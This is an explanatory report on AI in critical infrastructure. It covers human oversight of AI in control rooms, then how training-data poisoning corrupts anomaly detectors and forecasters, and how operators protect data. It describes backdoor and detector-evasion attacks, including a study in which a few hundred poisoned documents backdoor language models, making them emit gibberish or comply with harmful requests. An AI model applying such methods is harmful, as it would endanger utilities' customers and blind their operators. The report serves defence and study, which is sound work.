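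| Medium | May suggest specific actions to the operator, who decides | May act alone |
| Lowest | May take limited actions alone | May act alone |

The group draws this distinction because generative models can respond differently to the same input, while other machine learning can be deterministic and therefore easier to test. This is a weak argument for letting non-generative models act alone in the most dangerous systems. A deterministic model repeats its mistakes but can still make many of them, and nobody can test every combination of readings that a power grid will produce. CISA is more cautious and advises utilities to limit active control by any AI without a human in the loop.

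A fictional case in the same briefing also shows that a human decision may add little protection. An operator raises the power limit for a vehicle-charging station on the advice of an AI assistant, which relied on a faulty forecast. The station overloads its supply line, and the area loses power. The operator makes the final decision, but his system has no link to the live grid data that would have warned him sooner.

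The suppliers largely agree with CISA and its partner agencies that utilities almost certainly should not let language models make safety decisions. Choi, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations*, see other uses for the models in forecasting and in matching possible actions to alarms, subject to rigorous testing and human oversight. But if an operator accepts whatever the model suggests, the model is in effect making the safety decisions.

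The person with authority over the AI also has to be able to use that authority. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites an account in which an effective overseer needs causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Roughly, the person must be able to change what happens, know enough to judge when to do so, be able to act on that judgement, and want to do the job properly. The Tempe operator had a brake and a view of the road but was looking at her phone. FirstEnergy's operators could have acted but did not know they needed to.

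### The time test

A person can prevent harm only if there is enough time, which gives a simple test:

time to notice + time to diagnose + time to act < time until the process becomes dangerous

Many grid disturbances develop too quickly for a person to intervene. Suppose a grid running at 50 hertz loses a large power station and the frequency starts falling by half a hertz per second. If protective equipment begins disconnecting customers at 49 hertz, there are only two seconds to prevent the disconnections. An operator could barely read the alarm in that time, so automatic equipment has to respond. People can still set its limits beforehand and review its performance afterwards. Gaube and colleagues call this slower work systemic oversight, which also includes retraining or redesigning a model that has begun to go wrong.

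Water quality often changes much more slowly. Suppose that an AI component wrongly stops adding chlorine to the water entering the town's tank. The tank holds 400 cubic metres, and 30 cubic metres flow in and out every hour. If the water mixes thoroughly, the chlorine concentration after *t* hours is:

C(t) = C(0) × e^(−30t/400)

If the chlorine concentration starts at 0.5 milligrams per litre and the minimum acceptable level is 0.2, the water stays acceptable for about 12 hours. Chlorine also breaks down by itself, so the real time would be shorter. A meter with an alarm set at 0.4 would alert the operator after three hours, leaving nine to find the fault and restore the dose. But if the company relies on one hand-drawn sample a day, it may take up to 24 hours to notice the drop, which is too long even for this slow process.

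An operator needs to be able to work out what is wrong, as well as notice the problem quickly. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured the aircraft's speed, and the automation handed control to the pilots. One of them raised the nose, and the aircraft stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. The remedy was to lower the nose. The aircraft crashed four minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors failed, but more than a minute into the emergency it was still above 30,000 feet, with plenty of room to recover. The pilots knew at once that something was wrong, and they had working controls, but they never correctly diagnosed the problem.

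The cockpit's design made the stall harder to diagnose. When the nose rose far enough, the computer rejected the readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Lowering the nose was the right response, but it made the readings valid again and restarted the warning. Neither pilot could tell from the controls what the other was doing. Elish points out that certification treats an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. This rule doesn't ensure that a real pilot can use that time effectively.

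### Published practices and the evidence for them

Most of the recommended practices shorten one of the three times in the test. Intervention points bring a problem to somebody's attention sooner. Where AI changes control logic, CISA suggests using safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors or changes in the system's state to trigger a human decision. In the chlorine example, an alarm at 0.4 milligrams per litre leaves nine hours to respond, while one at 0.25 leaves three. But a more sensitive threshold will also produce more false alarms. CISA gives no measurements of how well intervention points work, so the case for them rests on this kind of reasoning.

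Independent sensors help staff diagnose problems. CISA recommends training staff to check an AI component's output against other evidence, such as vibration, temperature or voltage readings, or what they can see and hear. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 shows why this matters. According to Elish, the control room had no direct indicator of the level of cooling water in one part of the system, and the operators had to infer it from the level in another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that too much water was flowing and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted.

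However, an accurate instrument helps only if operators check it. The students in Skitka's experiment had accurate gauges but usually followed the faulty aid. A utility would probably do better to have software compare the AI output with the independent reading and alert operators when the two differ.

There is some experimental evidence that filtering out less important alarms helps operators make fewer errors. In *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025), 92 volunteers, mostly chemical engineering students, ran a simulated formaldehyde plant, and the analysis covered 87 of them. In the hardest of three scenarios, a cooling fault set off a flood of alarms, and participants had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes, by which time a field worker should have repaired the fault. The group with filtered alarms made fewer errors than a group without filtering.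 If filtering had no effect, a difference this large would occur about 3% of the time. However, this was one of about 30 comparisons between the two groups, so it is suggestive at best. Error rates did not differ significantly in the two easier scenarios, which had no alarm flood.

Amazu and colleagues also report that the group with filtered alarms had longer response times, which they treat as a drawback. But in the hardest scenario, "response time" meant roughly how long a participant kept the temperature under control, so a longer time seems to be a success. However, the paper also reports that the group without filtering adjusted the controls more accurately.

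Written procedures save people from devising a response during an emergency. CISA wants them to cover routine work with AI and incidents, and wants staff to know what to do when an AI output is invalid. *Human Factors in Alarm Response Procedures* credits checklists with a major part in making nuclear power and aviation safer. Whether procedures are on screen or on paper may matter less. In the formaldehyde experiment, participants with on-screen procedures responded faster than those with paper ones in the simplest scenario, but the consequences for the plant did not differ significantly during the alarm flood.

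Logs are mainly useful after an incident. CISA recommends recording an AI component's inputs and outputs and giving it an identity in the logs distinct from those of people and other machines. Without a distinct identity, an investigator might see that a pump stopped at 2:10 a.m. but not whether a person or a model stopped it. Logs can also show that approval has become a formality, for example when an operator accepts 500 recommendations in a row within two seconds each.

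Taking over also requires practice. Two of the three pilots on Flight 447 had spent most of their flying hours in highly automated Airbus aircraft, and Elish cites a journalist's account suggesting that loss of skill was a main reason they failed to recover from the stall. Bainbridge proposed letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them simulator practice where that was impractical. She noted, however, that simulators cannot reproduce faults nobody has thought of. CISA argues that keeping people involved in decisions helps to maintain their skills. This is plausible, but approving a recommendation gives much less practice than running the process. How often operators need to practise is an open question, which a utility could partly answer by timing them in regular drills.

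### What explanations add

Explaining an AI component's output should speed up diagnosis. If the pump scheduler sets all the pumps to run at midnight, knowing that the model predicts a surge in demand at 5 a.m. would help the operator. CISA encourages utilities to ask for such explanations and to prefer models that people can interpret. But it notes that explanation tools exist to help AI developers, and calls their adequacy for OT "an open question".

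Research in other fields gives reasons to doubt that explanations improve oversight. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, reviews studies in which explanations did not help people use algorithmic predictions better. Some explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, and in one study trust rose even though the explanations were unrelated to how the algorithm worked. In another, people who could see how a model worked were worse at catching its errors. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* notes that explanations can help users learn, but that is different from helping an operator spot a bad recommendation during an emergency. None of this evidence comes from control rooms.

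Tools that give advice as well as information have produced mixed results in simulated control rooms. Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, tested 47 people in a simulated formaldehyde plant. Some had an AI system that described the problem and recommended a procedure, updating it as conditions changed. The researchers reported lower perceived workload and better situational awareness with the system. *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024), by several of the same researchers, found that decision support could improve performance and reduce workload, but that situational awareness might fall as operators came to depend on it. Both findings could hold if support helps operators follow the process at first but they gradually stop monitoring it themselves out of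 habit, in which case a short experiment would mostly capture the benefit.

A simpler method is to have operators record their own judgement before they see the AI's recommendation. Green cites two studies in which this improved the joint decisions of people and AI. The method takes time, so it would suit the chlorine problem but not the falling grid frequency.

### Does a human check only move the blame?

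The main objection to relying on human oversight is that it may protect a company better than the public. Elish calls the supervisor of an automated system a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the supervisor takes the blame for an accident, even one they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

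Before the Three Mile Island accident, the plant's managers had ignored recurring trouble with the filters that started it, and the control room gave its operators misleading information, but newspapers blamed human error. Soon after the Tempe crash, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and would not rule out charges against the operator. The NTSB criticised the company's design and management much later.

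Elish does not think that operators always take the blame when an automated system fails. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave several patients massive overdoses because of a software error. The press blamed the machine and not the technicians, partly because the story became public only after months of inquiry had established the cause. The technicians also could not see the fault on their screens. Utilities that keep good logs and investigate before they assign blame may therefore treat their operators more fairly, although this does not prevent accidents.

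Green makes a broader case against oversight as a policy. He examined 41 policy documents on government algorithms from around the world, of which 20 restricted decisions made solely by machine, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful". He argues that the evidence supports none of these approaches, because people often reject good algorithmic advice and accept bad advice. London police using live facial recognition, for example, judged its matches correct at three times the true rate. In his view, a human check also makes it easier to adopt a poor algorithm, because officials can cite the check as a safeguard and blame the person who did it if something goes wrong. He says an algorithm that needs frequent correction should be improved or abandoned.

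Most of Green's examples concern courts, policing and welfare, where it can take a long time to find out whether a decision was right, and people may never agree. A water level is easier to check, and an operator usually learns within hours whether a pumping plan worked. This should make it easier to catch errors and train people. But Green's argument about blame applies equally to a utility, and automation bias affects operators as well as judges.

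Gaube and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They warn that badly designed oversight creates an "illusion of human control", in which people have responsibility but no power to prevent harm. They reply that a company can design oversight for a specific purpose and then evaluate it. The least demanding purpose is handover, where a person takes over when the AI fails or reaches its limits. Error detection is harder, because the person must recognise a wrong output and decide whether to override it. The most ambitious purpose is for the person and the AI together to do better than either would alone. People can also share the work. An operator might watch individual outputs while an engineer looks for a gradual decline in accuracy, so neither has to catch everything in real time.

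This is a framework, and the paper acknowledges that the conditions for effective oversight are still poorly understood. Green's remedy is similar, but he puts the burden of proof on the organisation that wants to use the algorithm. Before adopting it, the organisation would have to show through experiments, first with laypeople and then with the professionals who will use it, that people can oversee it. Monitoring would continue afterwards.

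A utility could test its operators in a simulator by feeding them wrong AI outputs and counting how many they catch in time. To show with 95% confidence that they catch at least 90%, it would need at least 29 trials, even with no misses. A crew that catches exactly 90% would still catch 28 in a row about 5.2% of the time, but 29 in a row only about 4.7%, which is below the 5% threshold. The test would probably overstate how well operators perform on the job, because people expect trouble in a drill but not on a quiet night shift. If a crew still missed several of the 29, the utility would have a strong reason not to count human oversight among its safeguards, and to rely on automatic limits or leave the AI component switched off.

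## How corrupted training data changes what a model does

An AI component learns its behaviour from data, so errors in the data can become errors in its behaviour. These errors may be especially hard for people checking its output to catch. For example, a model trained on readings from a faulty gauge can closely match the historical records even though both are wrong. Data can be corrupted by accident, as in this example, or through data poisoning, in which somebody deliberately corrupts it to make the trained model behave wrongly.

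### How training turns data into behaviour

A conventional program follows rules that a programmer wrote. The designer of a learned model chooses only the form of a calculation and leaves some numbers in it, called parameters, for training to fill in. Suppose that the water company predicts the town's hourly demand from the temperature:

predicted demand = a + b × temperature

Training compares the model's predictions with past demand and finds the values of *a* and *b* that minimize the total squared error. A neural network may have millions or billions of parameters, and training adjusts them in many small steps, each meant to reduce the error on a batch of examples. Either way, every record can influence the result, and this basic procedure cannot distinguish true records from false ones.

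Suppose a software fault inflated a random tenth of the company's past demand readings by half. The average reading would be 5% too high, and so would the forecasts. When the town was about to use 30 cubic metres an hour, the model would typically predict about 31.5. Testing the model against the same history would not expose the problem, because its predictions would match the inflated average. Correcting the database would not fix the model either, because its parameters would not change until the company retrained it.

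Many anomaly detectors learn only from records of normal operation, because a plant has plenty of these and few records of faults or attacks. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* that bad records in this data change what the detector treats as normal.

### How a week of bad readings can hide a fault

A simple detector can illustrate the effect. Suppose the pressure in a water main averages 5.0 bar with a standard deviation of 0.1 bar, and the detector sounds an alarm when a reading is more than three standard deviations from the average. It therefore accepts anything from 4.7 to 5.3 bar.

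Now suppose that 2% of the training history came from a faulty gauge whose readings centred on 6.0 bar, with the same scatter. The detector would learn these values:

- Average: 0.98 × 5.0 + 0.02 × 6.0 = 5.02 bar
- Variance: 0.1² + 0.02 × 0.98 × (6.0 − 5.0)² = 0.0296
- Standard deviation: √0.0296 ≈ 0.172 bar
- Accepted range: 5.02 ± 3 × 0.172, or about 4.5 to 5.5 bar

A real fault that raised the pressure to 5.4 bar would have triggered the original alarm, but it would not trigger the new detector. The average has hardly changed, and most of the damage comes from the increase in the standard deviation. The standard deviation depends on squared distances from the average, so a reading 1 bar away counts a hundred times as much as one 0.1 bar away.

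Two per cent of a year is about a week, but less than three days of bad readings in a year's history would hide the fault at 5.4 bar.

The contaminated detector might look like an improvement to control-room staff who are tired of false alarms, giving them little reason to complain. If the detector takes one reading a minute and normal pressure follows a bell curve, the original limits would produce about four false alarms a day, while the wider ones would produce about one every five years.

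### Three classes of poisoning

The arithmetic would be the same if a person had falsified the readings, but an attacker can also choose which errors to cause. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025) defines poisoning as an attack during the training stage and divides it into three classes by its effect on the model.

Availability poisoning makes a model worse at everything, so that its owner can no longer rely on it. A demand forecaster, for example, might be off by 20% on most days. This damage is usually the easiest to notice because it shows up in the accuracy figures that engineers already monitor.

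Targeted poisoning changes the model's output in a few chosen cases. The forecaster might work well all year except on one public holiday, when it predicts far too little demand. If its error normally averages 3%, an extra 30 percentage points on that day would raise the yearly average to only about 3.1%. NIST calls targeted attacks "notoriously challenging to defend against", although researchers have developed most of them on images.

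Backdoor poisoning makes a model misbehave only when its input contains a particular trigger. In 2017, researchers added a small patch to some of a classifier's training images and changed the labels on those images. The classifier learned to connect the patch with the false label and misread any image with the patch. In infrastructure, the trigger might be an unusual pattern in the recent readings that a forecasting model uses.

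Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal a backdoor. If the trigger appears by chance in one of every million normal records, a test on 10,000 records has about a 1% chance of including it. Examining the training data may not help much either. NIST cites research showing that, without further assumptions about the attack, nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a natural feature of the data. A model learns "this patch means a stop sign" in the same way it learns any other correlation.

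In November 2026, NIST released a draft successor to this taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), which is open for comment until December 18. The draft focuses on attacks on AI agents and adds a separate index for them, according to a NIST bulletin (2026). Both documents use the term "super intelligence" for AI, in line with current US government usage.

Telecommunications researchers sometimes use the word "poisoning" more broadly. *Towards a Multi-Layer Defence Framework for Securing Near-Real-Time Operations in Open RAN* (2025), for example, applies it to false performance measurements that an attacker feeds to a mobile network's live control software. This is a separate problem from corrupted training data, because such measurements can mislead a model that was trained on sound data.

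### Where bad data can enter

Each source of training data can fail by accident or through tampering:

| Entry point | Example of an accident | What an attacker would need |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor archives | A faulty gauge, or an incident filed as normal operation | Access to the stored records or a copy of them |
| Datasets from vendors or the public | Wrong labels | Influence over the dataset's source or the people who label it |
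| Pretrained models | Flaws in data that the utility has never seen | Influence over the developer's data or software, or the finished model |
| Retraining on live data | A sensor that drifts slowly | Control of something that supplies the data |
| Data pooled between operators | One member's bad meters | Control of one or more members' systems |

Sensor archives often contain errors with mundane causes. Ozbek and colleagues mention missing labels, incident times that do not match the readings, and carelessly merged files. Any of these can leave data from an attack or fault in a dataset marked as normal. Errors can also go unnoticed for months, as they could in ERCOT's market data, which is long enough for them to end up in a training set.

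Engineers may assemble a training set from exported archives, alarm logs and files on their workstations. Someone who tampers with an exported copy could affect the model without touching the plant's controls or changing the original archive.

A utility that uses outside data depends on people it does not supervise. *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (2026) gives the examples of a corrupted dataset on a public hosting site and a compromised labelling contractor. A pretrained model is even harder to inspect, because the buyer may receive the parameters without the training data. An attacker could also alter the parameters directly, which NIST calls model poisoning. NIST describes designing models that can withstand such tampering in the supply chain as "a critical open problem".

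Retraining on live data, as in the Dutch waterworks, keeps a model accurate as equipment and demand change, but it can also let in bad data each time. Suppose a pressure detector is retrained every week on the latest readings, and its gauge starts to drift upwards by 0.01 bar a week. Each week's change is too small to trigger an alarm. After a year the gauge reads about half a bar too high, and the alarm limits have risen with it.

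Operators can also use federated learning to train a shared model without sharing raw data. Each participant trains a model on its own data and sends only the changes in the parameters to a central server, which combines them. *Data Poisoning* (2024) notes that this suits electricity forecasting because customers are reluctant to share their consumption data. Combining the changes dilutes the effect of any one corrupted participant, but gives attackers more participants to target. NIST reports that degrading the shared model's overall accuracy usually requires control of a large percentage of the participants. Planting a backdoor can require fewer, though most backdoors disappear if the compromised participants stop contributing regularly.

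### Experiments on industrial detectors

Researchers have tested poisoning mainly on data recorded at scaled-down plants. One popular dataset comes from SWaT, a small water treatment plant in Singapore. It contains readings from the plant's sensors and equipment, taken every second over seven days of normal operation and four days that included 36 staged attacks.

Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, used this data in what they describe as the first study of poisoning against neural-network detectors that retrain on a plant's live data. The hypothetical attacker wants to overfill or drain a water tank by falsifying its level sensor. Normally the detector would flag the false reading because it did not fit with the rest of the plant's data. The attacker therefore sends false readings beforehand, so that retraining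 on them stops the detector from flagging the later attack. The study assumes that the attacker controls one sensor and knows everything about the detector, including when it retrains.

The team recreated seven of the SWaT attacks and tried to hide them from four versions of the detector, which differed in how many successive readings they examined together. The more successful of two methods hid six of the attacks from all four versions and the seventh from only one. Hiding some attacks took just one or two batches of false data. But on artificial signals, the attacker often needed more false data than the original training set contained. Adding that much would take so long that natural changes in the plant could undo the poisoning, or an operator could notice it. The researchers concluded that the detectors had "a certain inherent robustness".

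Nobody carried out these attacks on a working plant, and the recorded data does not show how the tank would respond to the false readings. In the study's scenario, the same readings reach both the detector and the controller that runs the pumps, so the tank would begin to respond while the poisoning was still under way. This might expose the attacker early. The assumption of complete knowledge also favours the attacker, although Kravchik and colleagues consider it realistic for state-backed attackers.

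NIST lists this study under availability poisoning, but the boundaries between its classes are less clear in practice than its definitions suggest. The detector still works on normal data and misses an attack that someone chose in advance, which fits NIST's description of targeted poisoning at least as well.

Ozbek and colleagues examined the more ordinary case of a detector trained once on archived data. They contaminated SWaT training data in three ways and measured the effect on 11 types of detector. Two of the methods put attack records among the normal data, as a labelling mistake or deliberate tampering might. The third added random noise to some genuine normal records. Contamination ranged from 1% to 10% of the size of the clean training set.

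Mislabelled attacks did the most damage, especially to detectors that judge a new reading by its distance from similar readings in the training data, probably because a single attack mislabelled as normal can give later attacks a close match. Several other types of detector were relatively stable, including one that compares each sensor's value with a histogram of past values. Neural networks fell in between. Noise had comparatively little effect, but the team tested only one noise level.

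A detector's accuracy on clean data did not predict how well it withstood contamination, so a utility that buys the detector with the best test score learns little about its robustness. The type of detector is not a reliable guide either. Detectors that use principal component analysis, which summarises how sensors vary together, held up well in this study, but earlier researchers had distorted such detectors with a different kind of poisoning.

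The damage may be larger or smaller in real plants. For most of the detectors, the study split individual records between training and testing, so a mislabelled training record could come from the same attack as a test record, perhaps seconds apart. This probably makes contamination look worse than it would be if the next attack were unlike the last. But the team set the alarm thresholds with clean data, which a utility with a corrupted archive might not have.

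### Forecasts, traffic and mobile networks

Corrupted training data can make a model's forecasts wrong, which can lead people or software to make bad decisions. *A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ0 Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* (2025) simulates tampering with past electricity demand data. Models that learn from inflated figures tend to predict too much demand, so a utility may pay for power that nobody needs. An artificially low forecast would be more dangerous because it could leave too little power in reserve.

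An attacker might be able to harm a demand forecast without altering the demand records. *Data Poisoning* describes an experiment by Liang et al. in which false temperatures in the training data did this, even with software in place to detect tampering. A utility that protects its own meters but accepts weather data without checking it would still be exposed.

Other studies examine how a model's errors affect the equipment it influences. *Impact of Data Poisoning Attacks on Feasibility and Optimality* (2025) models an attack on neural networks that quickly estimate how much each power station should produce. The attacker alters the training data so that the network recommends more generation than necessary. The consequences would depend on whether conventional software or a person checked the recommendation before anyone acted on it.

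Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Intention*, test backdoors in forecasting models for small-scale power sources, such as rooftop solar panels, on local distribution grids. A backdoored model forecasts normally until a trigger appears in the recent data it receives, then gives a false forecast chosen by the attacker. In simulations of three grid-management tasks, the false forecasts disrupted operations. Chen and colleagues also found that the size of a forecasting error was a poor guide to the harm it caused. A small error at a critical hour can do more harm than a large one at a quiet time, so a utility that checks only average accuracy may overlook the most harmful errors.

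This attacker does not need to know the model's internal design, but must be able to influence both its training data and, later, its live inputs, which is demanding. *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Jean and Kuniyilh, 2026) reports a successful backdoor in models that detect and locate faults in electrical equipment, with 10% of the training data poisoned. This shows that the attack can work, but 10% of a year's records is more than five weeks of data, which is a lot to alter unnoticed.

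*Model-Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks against ITS Applications with Provable Convergence* (2025) studies data poisoning attacks on intelligent transport systems (ITS) and draws on earlier research into such attacks on models that estimate and predict traffic. These models can be hard to protect because much of their data comes from devices that no transport agency controls, such as the phones that supply data to Google's Project Green Light.

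In telecommunications, much of the concern is over open radio access networks (O-RAN), which let a mobile operator combine equipment and software from different suppliers. *From Telemetry to Intelligence* (2026) argues that the features that make these networks open, including third-party applications and the links between components, also give attackers more ways in. Compromised phones could also send the network false measurements, and its models might learn from them. *The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks* (2026) adds that the huge quantity of data in these networks makes it easier to introduce altered samples, and that the effects can last a long time. These are good reasons to expect a weakness, but they do not show how often an attack would succeed in a commercial network.

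### Why more clean data may not protect a language model

Utilities that use language models generally depend on models that other companies trained partly on public web text. Anyone can publish on the web, but the datasets are so large that an attacker might seem to need an enormous number of documents to affect a model.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found otherwise. The team, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The largest learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text, aiming to make the model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared.

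The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text for the largest models, compared with 0.0035% for the smallest. The backdoor's success therefore depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the total.

By contrast, more clean data would reduce the faulty gauge's effect. If the water company doubled its pressure history by adding good readings, the faulty gauge's share would fall from 2% to 1%, and the upper alarm limit would drop from 5.54 to 5.43 bar. This works because the detector reduces its whole history to an average and a spread. A language model has enough parameters to learn a rare association separately, and clean text that never contains the trigger does little to weaken it.

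Souly and colleagues found much the same when they fine-tuned existing models, that is, trained them further on a smaller set of examples. Here the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. The attack needed about as many poisoned examples among 100,000 clean ones as among 1,000. A utility that fine-tunes an assistant on its own manuals and incident reports therefore cannot assume that thousands of clean documents will cancel out a few hundred poisoned ones.

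The study shows that a large quantity of clean data is a poor defence against poisoning, but it does not show that somebody could use 250 web pages to sabotage a control-room assistant. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and the researchers did not test whether a similar number of documents could make an AI agent take a harmful action in particular circumstances. In one experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor. The researchers also did not test whether backdoors from the initial training would survive the later training that developers use to make a model helpful and safe, and earlier research on this is inconclusive.

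### The public record of real attacks

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of anyone poisoning an AI model in use at a power, water, transport or telecommunications operator. The experiments described above on industrial detectors and power grids used recorded data or simulations. NIST considers poisoning "difficult to mount in the real world" because the attacker needs control over the training process, and its documented cases all come from other fields.

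In 2016, Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter that learned from its conversations with users. Users poisoned it in less than 24 hours, and Microsoft took it down. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to try to corrupt Gmail's spam filter so that their later messages would get through. In another case, someone submitted many similar samples of one ransomware family to a virus-sharing platform, which caused VirusTotal to misclassify that family.

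All these systems kept learning from data that outsiders could send them. Most infrastructure models are less exposed, since outsiders cannot normally add readings to a utility's archive. The most similar infrastructure models are those that retrain on live data, especially data from customers' phones or other equipment.

The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that none has happened. *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* (Crichton, Ji and colleagues, 2024), a report on a workshop with US government officials and infrastructure companies, found that operators had well-established channels for sharing information about cyberattacks but nothing similar for AI. It also called for clarity on what counts as an AI incident and which incidents operators should report. A utility that found a corrupted training set might therefore fix it without telling anybody, and might never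 learn whether the cause was an attack or a mistake. Operators also made only limited use of AI in operational technology at the time, so attackers had few models to poison.

### Is poisoning less likely than ordinary intrusion?

One argument for worrying less about poisoning is that an attacker who can do it could often cause harm more directly. Somebody who controls a water-level sensor can try to overflow the tank immediately, without spending weeks teaching a detector to ignore the attack. Poisoning is slow and may fail, the attacker may not know whether it has worked, and the next retraining could undo it. Crichton and colleagues observe that capable and motivated attackers already target infrastructure. Such groups have little reason to choose poisoning when a simpler attack would work.

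Poisoned training data is much harder to notice than direct sabotage. If an intruder stops a pump, the water level starts to fall, and somebody will probably investigate within hours. If an intruder corrupts the pressure history so that the alarm limit rises from 5.3 to 5.5 bar, nothing visible happens until the pressure reaches that range. If faults push the pressure into that range once every two years on average, the corruption would stay hidden for about two years. By then the intruder could be long gone from the network, and an investigator might blame the missed alarm on a poor model.

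Poisoning can also make an ordinary attack more effective. In Kravchik's scenario, the attacker still falsifies the sensor readings and overflows the tank, and the poisoning only stops the detector from raising an alarm. A group that wants a quick disruption would gain little from this, but one that plans to stay hidden for months might think it worth the effort.

Sceptics of data poisoning are probably right about a utility's own sensor archive. An attacker usually has to break into the company to reach it, and an intruder who has done that has easier ways to cause harm. Broken gauges and mislabelled incidents are a more likely source of corrupted data than sabotage, and they can do the same damage. The argument about break-ins is weaker for public datasets and pretrained models, which an attacker could corrupt without breaking into the utility.

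## How operators protect training data and the model supply chain

An operator that finds bad training data often cannot tell whether a broken gauge, a careless file merge or an intruder caused it, so the most useful protections work against all three. The main official advice is the US National Security Agency's *AI Data Security* (May 2025), published with CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK. It sets out ten practices for organisations that use AI in their daily work, including infrastructure operators. These range from choosing reliable sources and recording where data came from to access control, encryption and secure deletion. Most are ordinary IT security applied to training data, and they mainly concern files and databases rather than the gauges that produce a utility's data.

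### From the gauge to the archive

A technician calibrates a gauge by comparing it with a reference instrument and correcting any difference. If technicians calibrated it every three months, the pressure gauge that drifted by 0.01 bar a week would never be off by more than about 0.13 bar.

Between calibrations, engineers can check instruments against one another, because the quantities they measure must be consistent. Suppose that over one day the inlet meter of the town's water tank records 740 cubic metres and the level rises by 20 centimetres. If the tank's floor area is 100 square metres, it has gained 20 cubic metres, so 720 must have left. If the outlet meter recorded only 650, either an instrument is wrong or the tank is leaking. The calculation does not show which, so engineers should leave that day's readings out of any training set until they find the cause. They should keep the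 readings but mark them as suspect, since a record of a fault may be useful later.

The readings then go into an archive. The people and programs that train models need to read it, but hardly any of them need to change it. If only the data historian can write to the archive, somebody who steals a data scientist's password cannot alter the archived readings. CISA recommends that the OT network push data out to a separate store, so that the AI system has no persistent connection into the plant. The store also needs protection from unauthorised readers, because an intruder could use a complete set of operating data to plan a more damaging attack.

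A provenance record shows where each batch of data came from, who changed it and when. The NSA recommends keeping it in a signed, append-only ledger, which lets people add entries but not alter old ones unnoticed. If an engineer corrects a reading, the corrected value is added as a new entry and the original stays. If a technician discovers in June that a gauge has been faulty since 3 March, the company can use the record to list every training set that contains the gauge's readings and every model trained on them, rather than having to suspect all its recent models.

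### What a hash proves

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file. If one pressure reading changes from 5.0 to 5.1, the fingerprint changes completely, and with a good modern hash nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same fingerprint. The water company can calculate the fingerprint when it exports a year of readings and again just before training. If the two match, the file has not changed in between.

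An intruder who can replace the file may also be able to replace the stored hash. Digital signatures deal with this. The person responsible for the data signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. NSA advises organisations to sign the original data, to require anyone who revises it to sign each revision, and to use signature methods designed to resist quantum computers. If the database fails its check at the start of a training run, organisations should abort the run and audit the database.

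Neither a hash nor a signature shows that the data is accurate. If a jammed sensor reports 3.6 metres all night, the company can still hash and sign the file. The signature shows only that somebody with the key approved this exact file, not that they checked the readings or that the key wasn't stolen. The protection also starts only when the company calculates the hash. Many sensors and controllers are too old to sign their own readings, so protection may not start until the data reaches the historian, and data altered before then still gets a valid signature.

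Hashes are particularly useful for public data. Some large image datasets are only lists of web links, and anyone who buys an expired domain controls what its links deliver. According to the NSA, gaining enough control to poison such a dataset often costs about $1,000 and sometimes as little as $60. If the dataset's curator published a hash of every item, downloaders can discard any item that has changed.

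### Screening and the median

Before training, an operator can screen the data for records that look wrong. NSA recommends doing this before every process that adjusts a model's parameters. A common screen uses the same rule as the pressure detector and rejects readings more than three standard deviations from the average, but bad data can distort both the average and the standard deviation. Suppose the faulty gauge, which reads about 6.0 bar instead of 5.0, supplied 10% of the history. The average would be 5.1 bar and the standard deviation about 0.32, so the rule would accept readings up to 6.05 bar, including about two-thirds of the faulty ones.

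Robust statistics are calculations that a minority of bad records cannot shift very far. The best-known is the median, the middle value when the readings are in order. Its counterpart for measuring spread is the median distance from the median. In this example, a fault turns the last of five readings from 5.2 into 9.2 bar:

| Readings (bar) | Average | Median | Standard deviation | Median distance from the median |
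|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8, 4.9, 5.0, 5.1, 5.2 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.14 | 0.1 |
| 4.8, 4.9, 5.0, 5.1, 9.2 | 5.8 | 5.0 | 1.70 | 0.1 |

The fault could turn the last reading into 9,000 bar without moving the median. It would have to corrupt at least three of the five readings to move the median to an arbitrary value. For data that follows a bell curve, the standard deviation is about 1.48 times the median distance, so an engineer can rebuild the three-standard-deviation rule from the median and the median distance. On the history with 10% faulty readings, the rebuilt rule would reject anything above about 5.36 bar, which removes nearly all the faulty gauge's readings.

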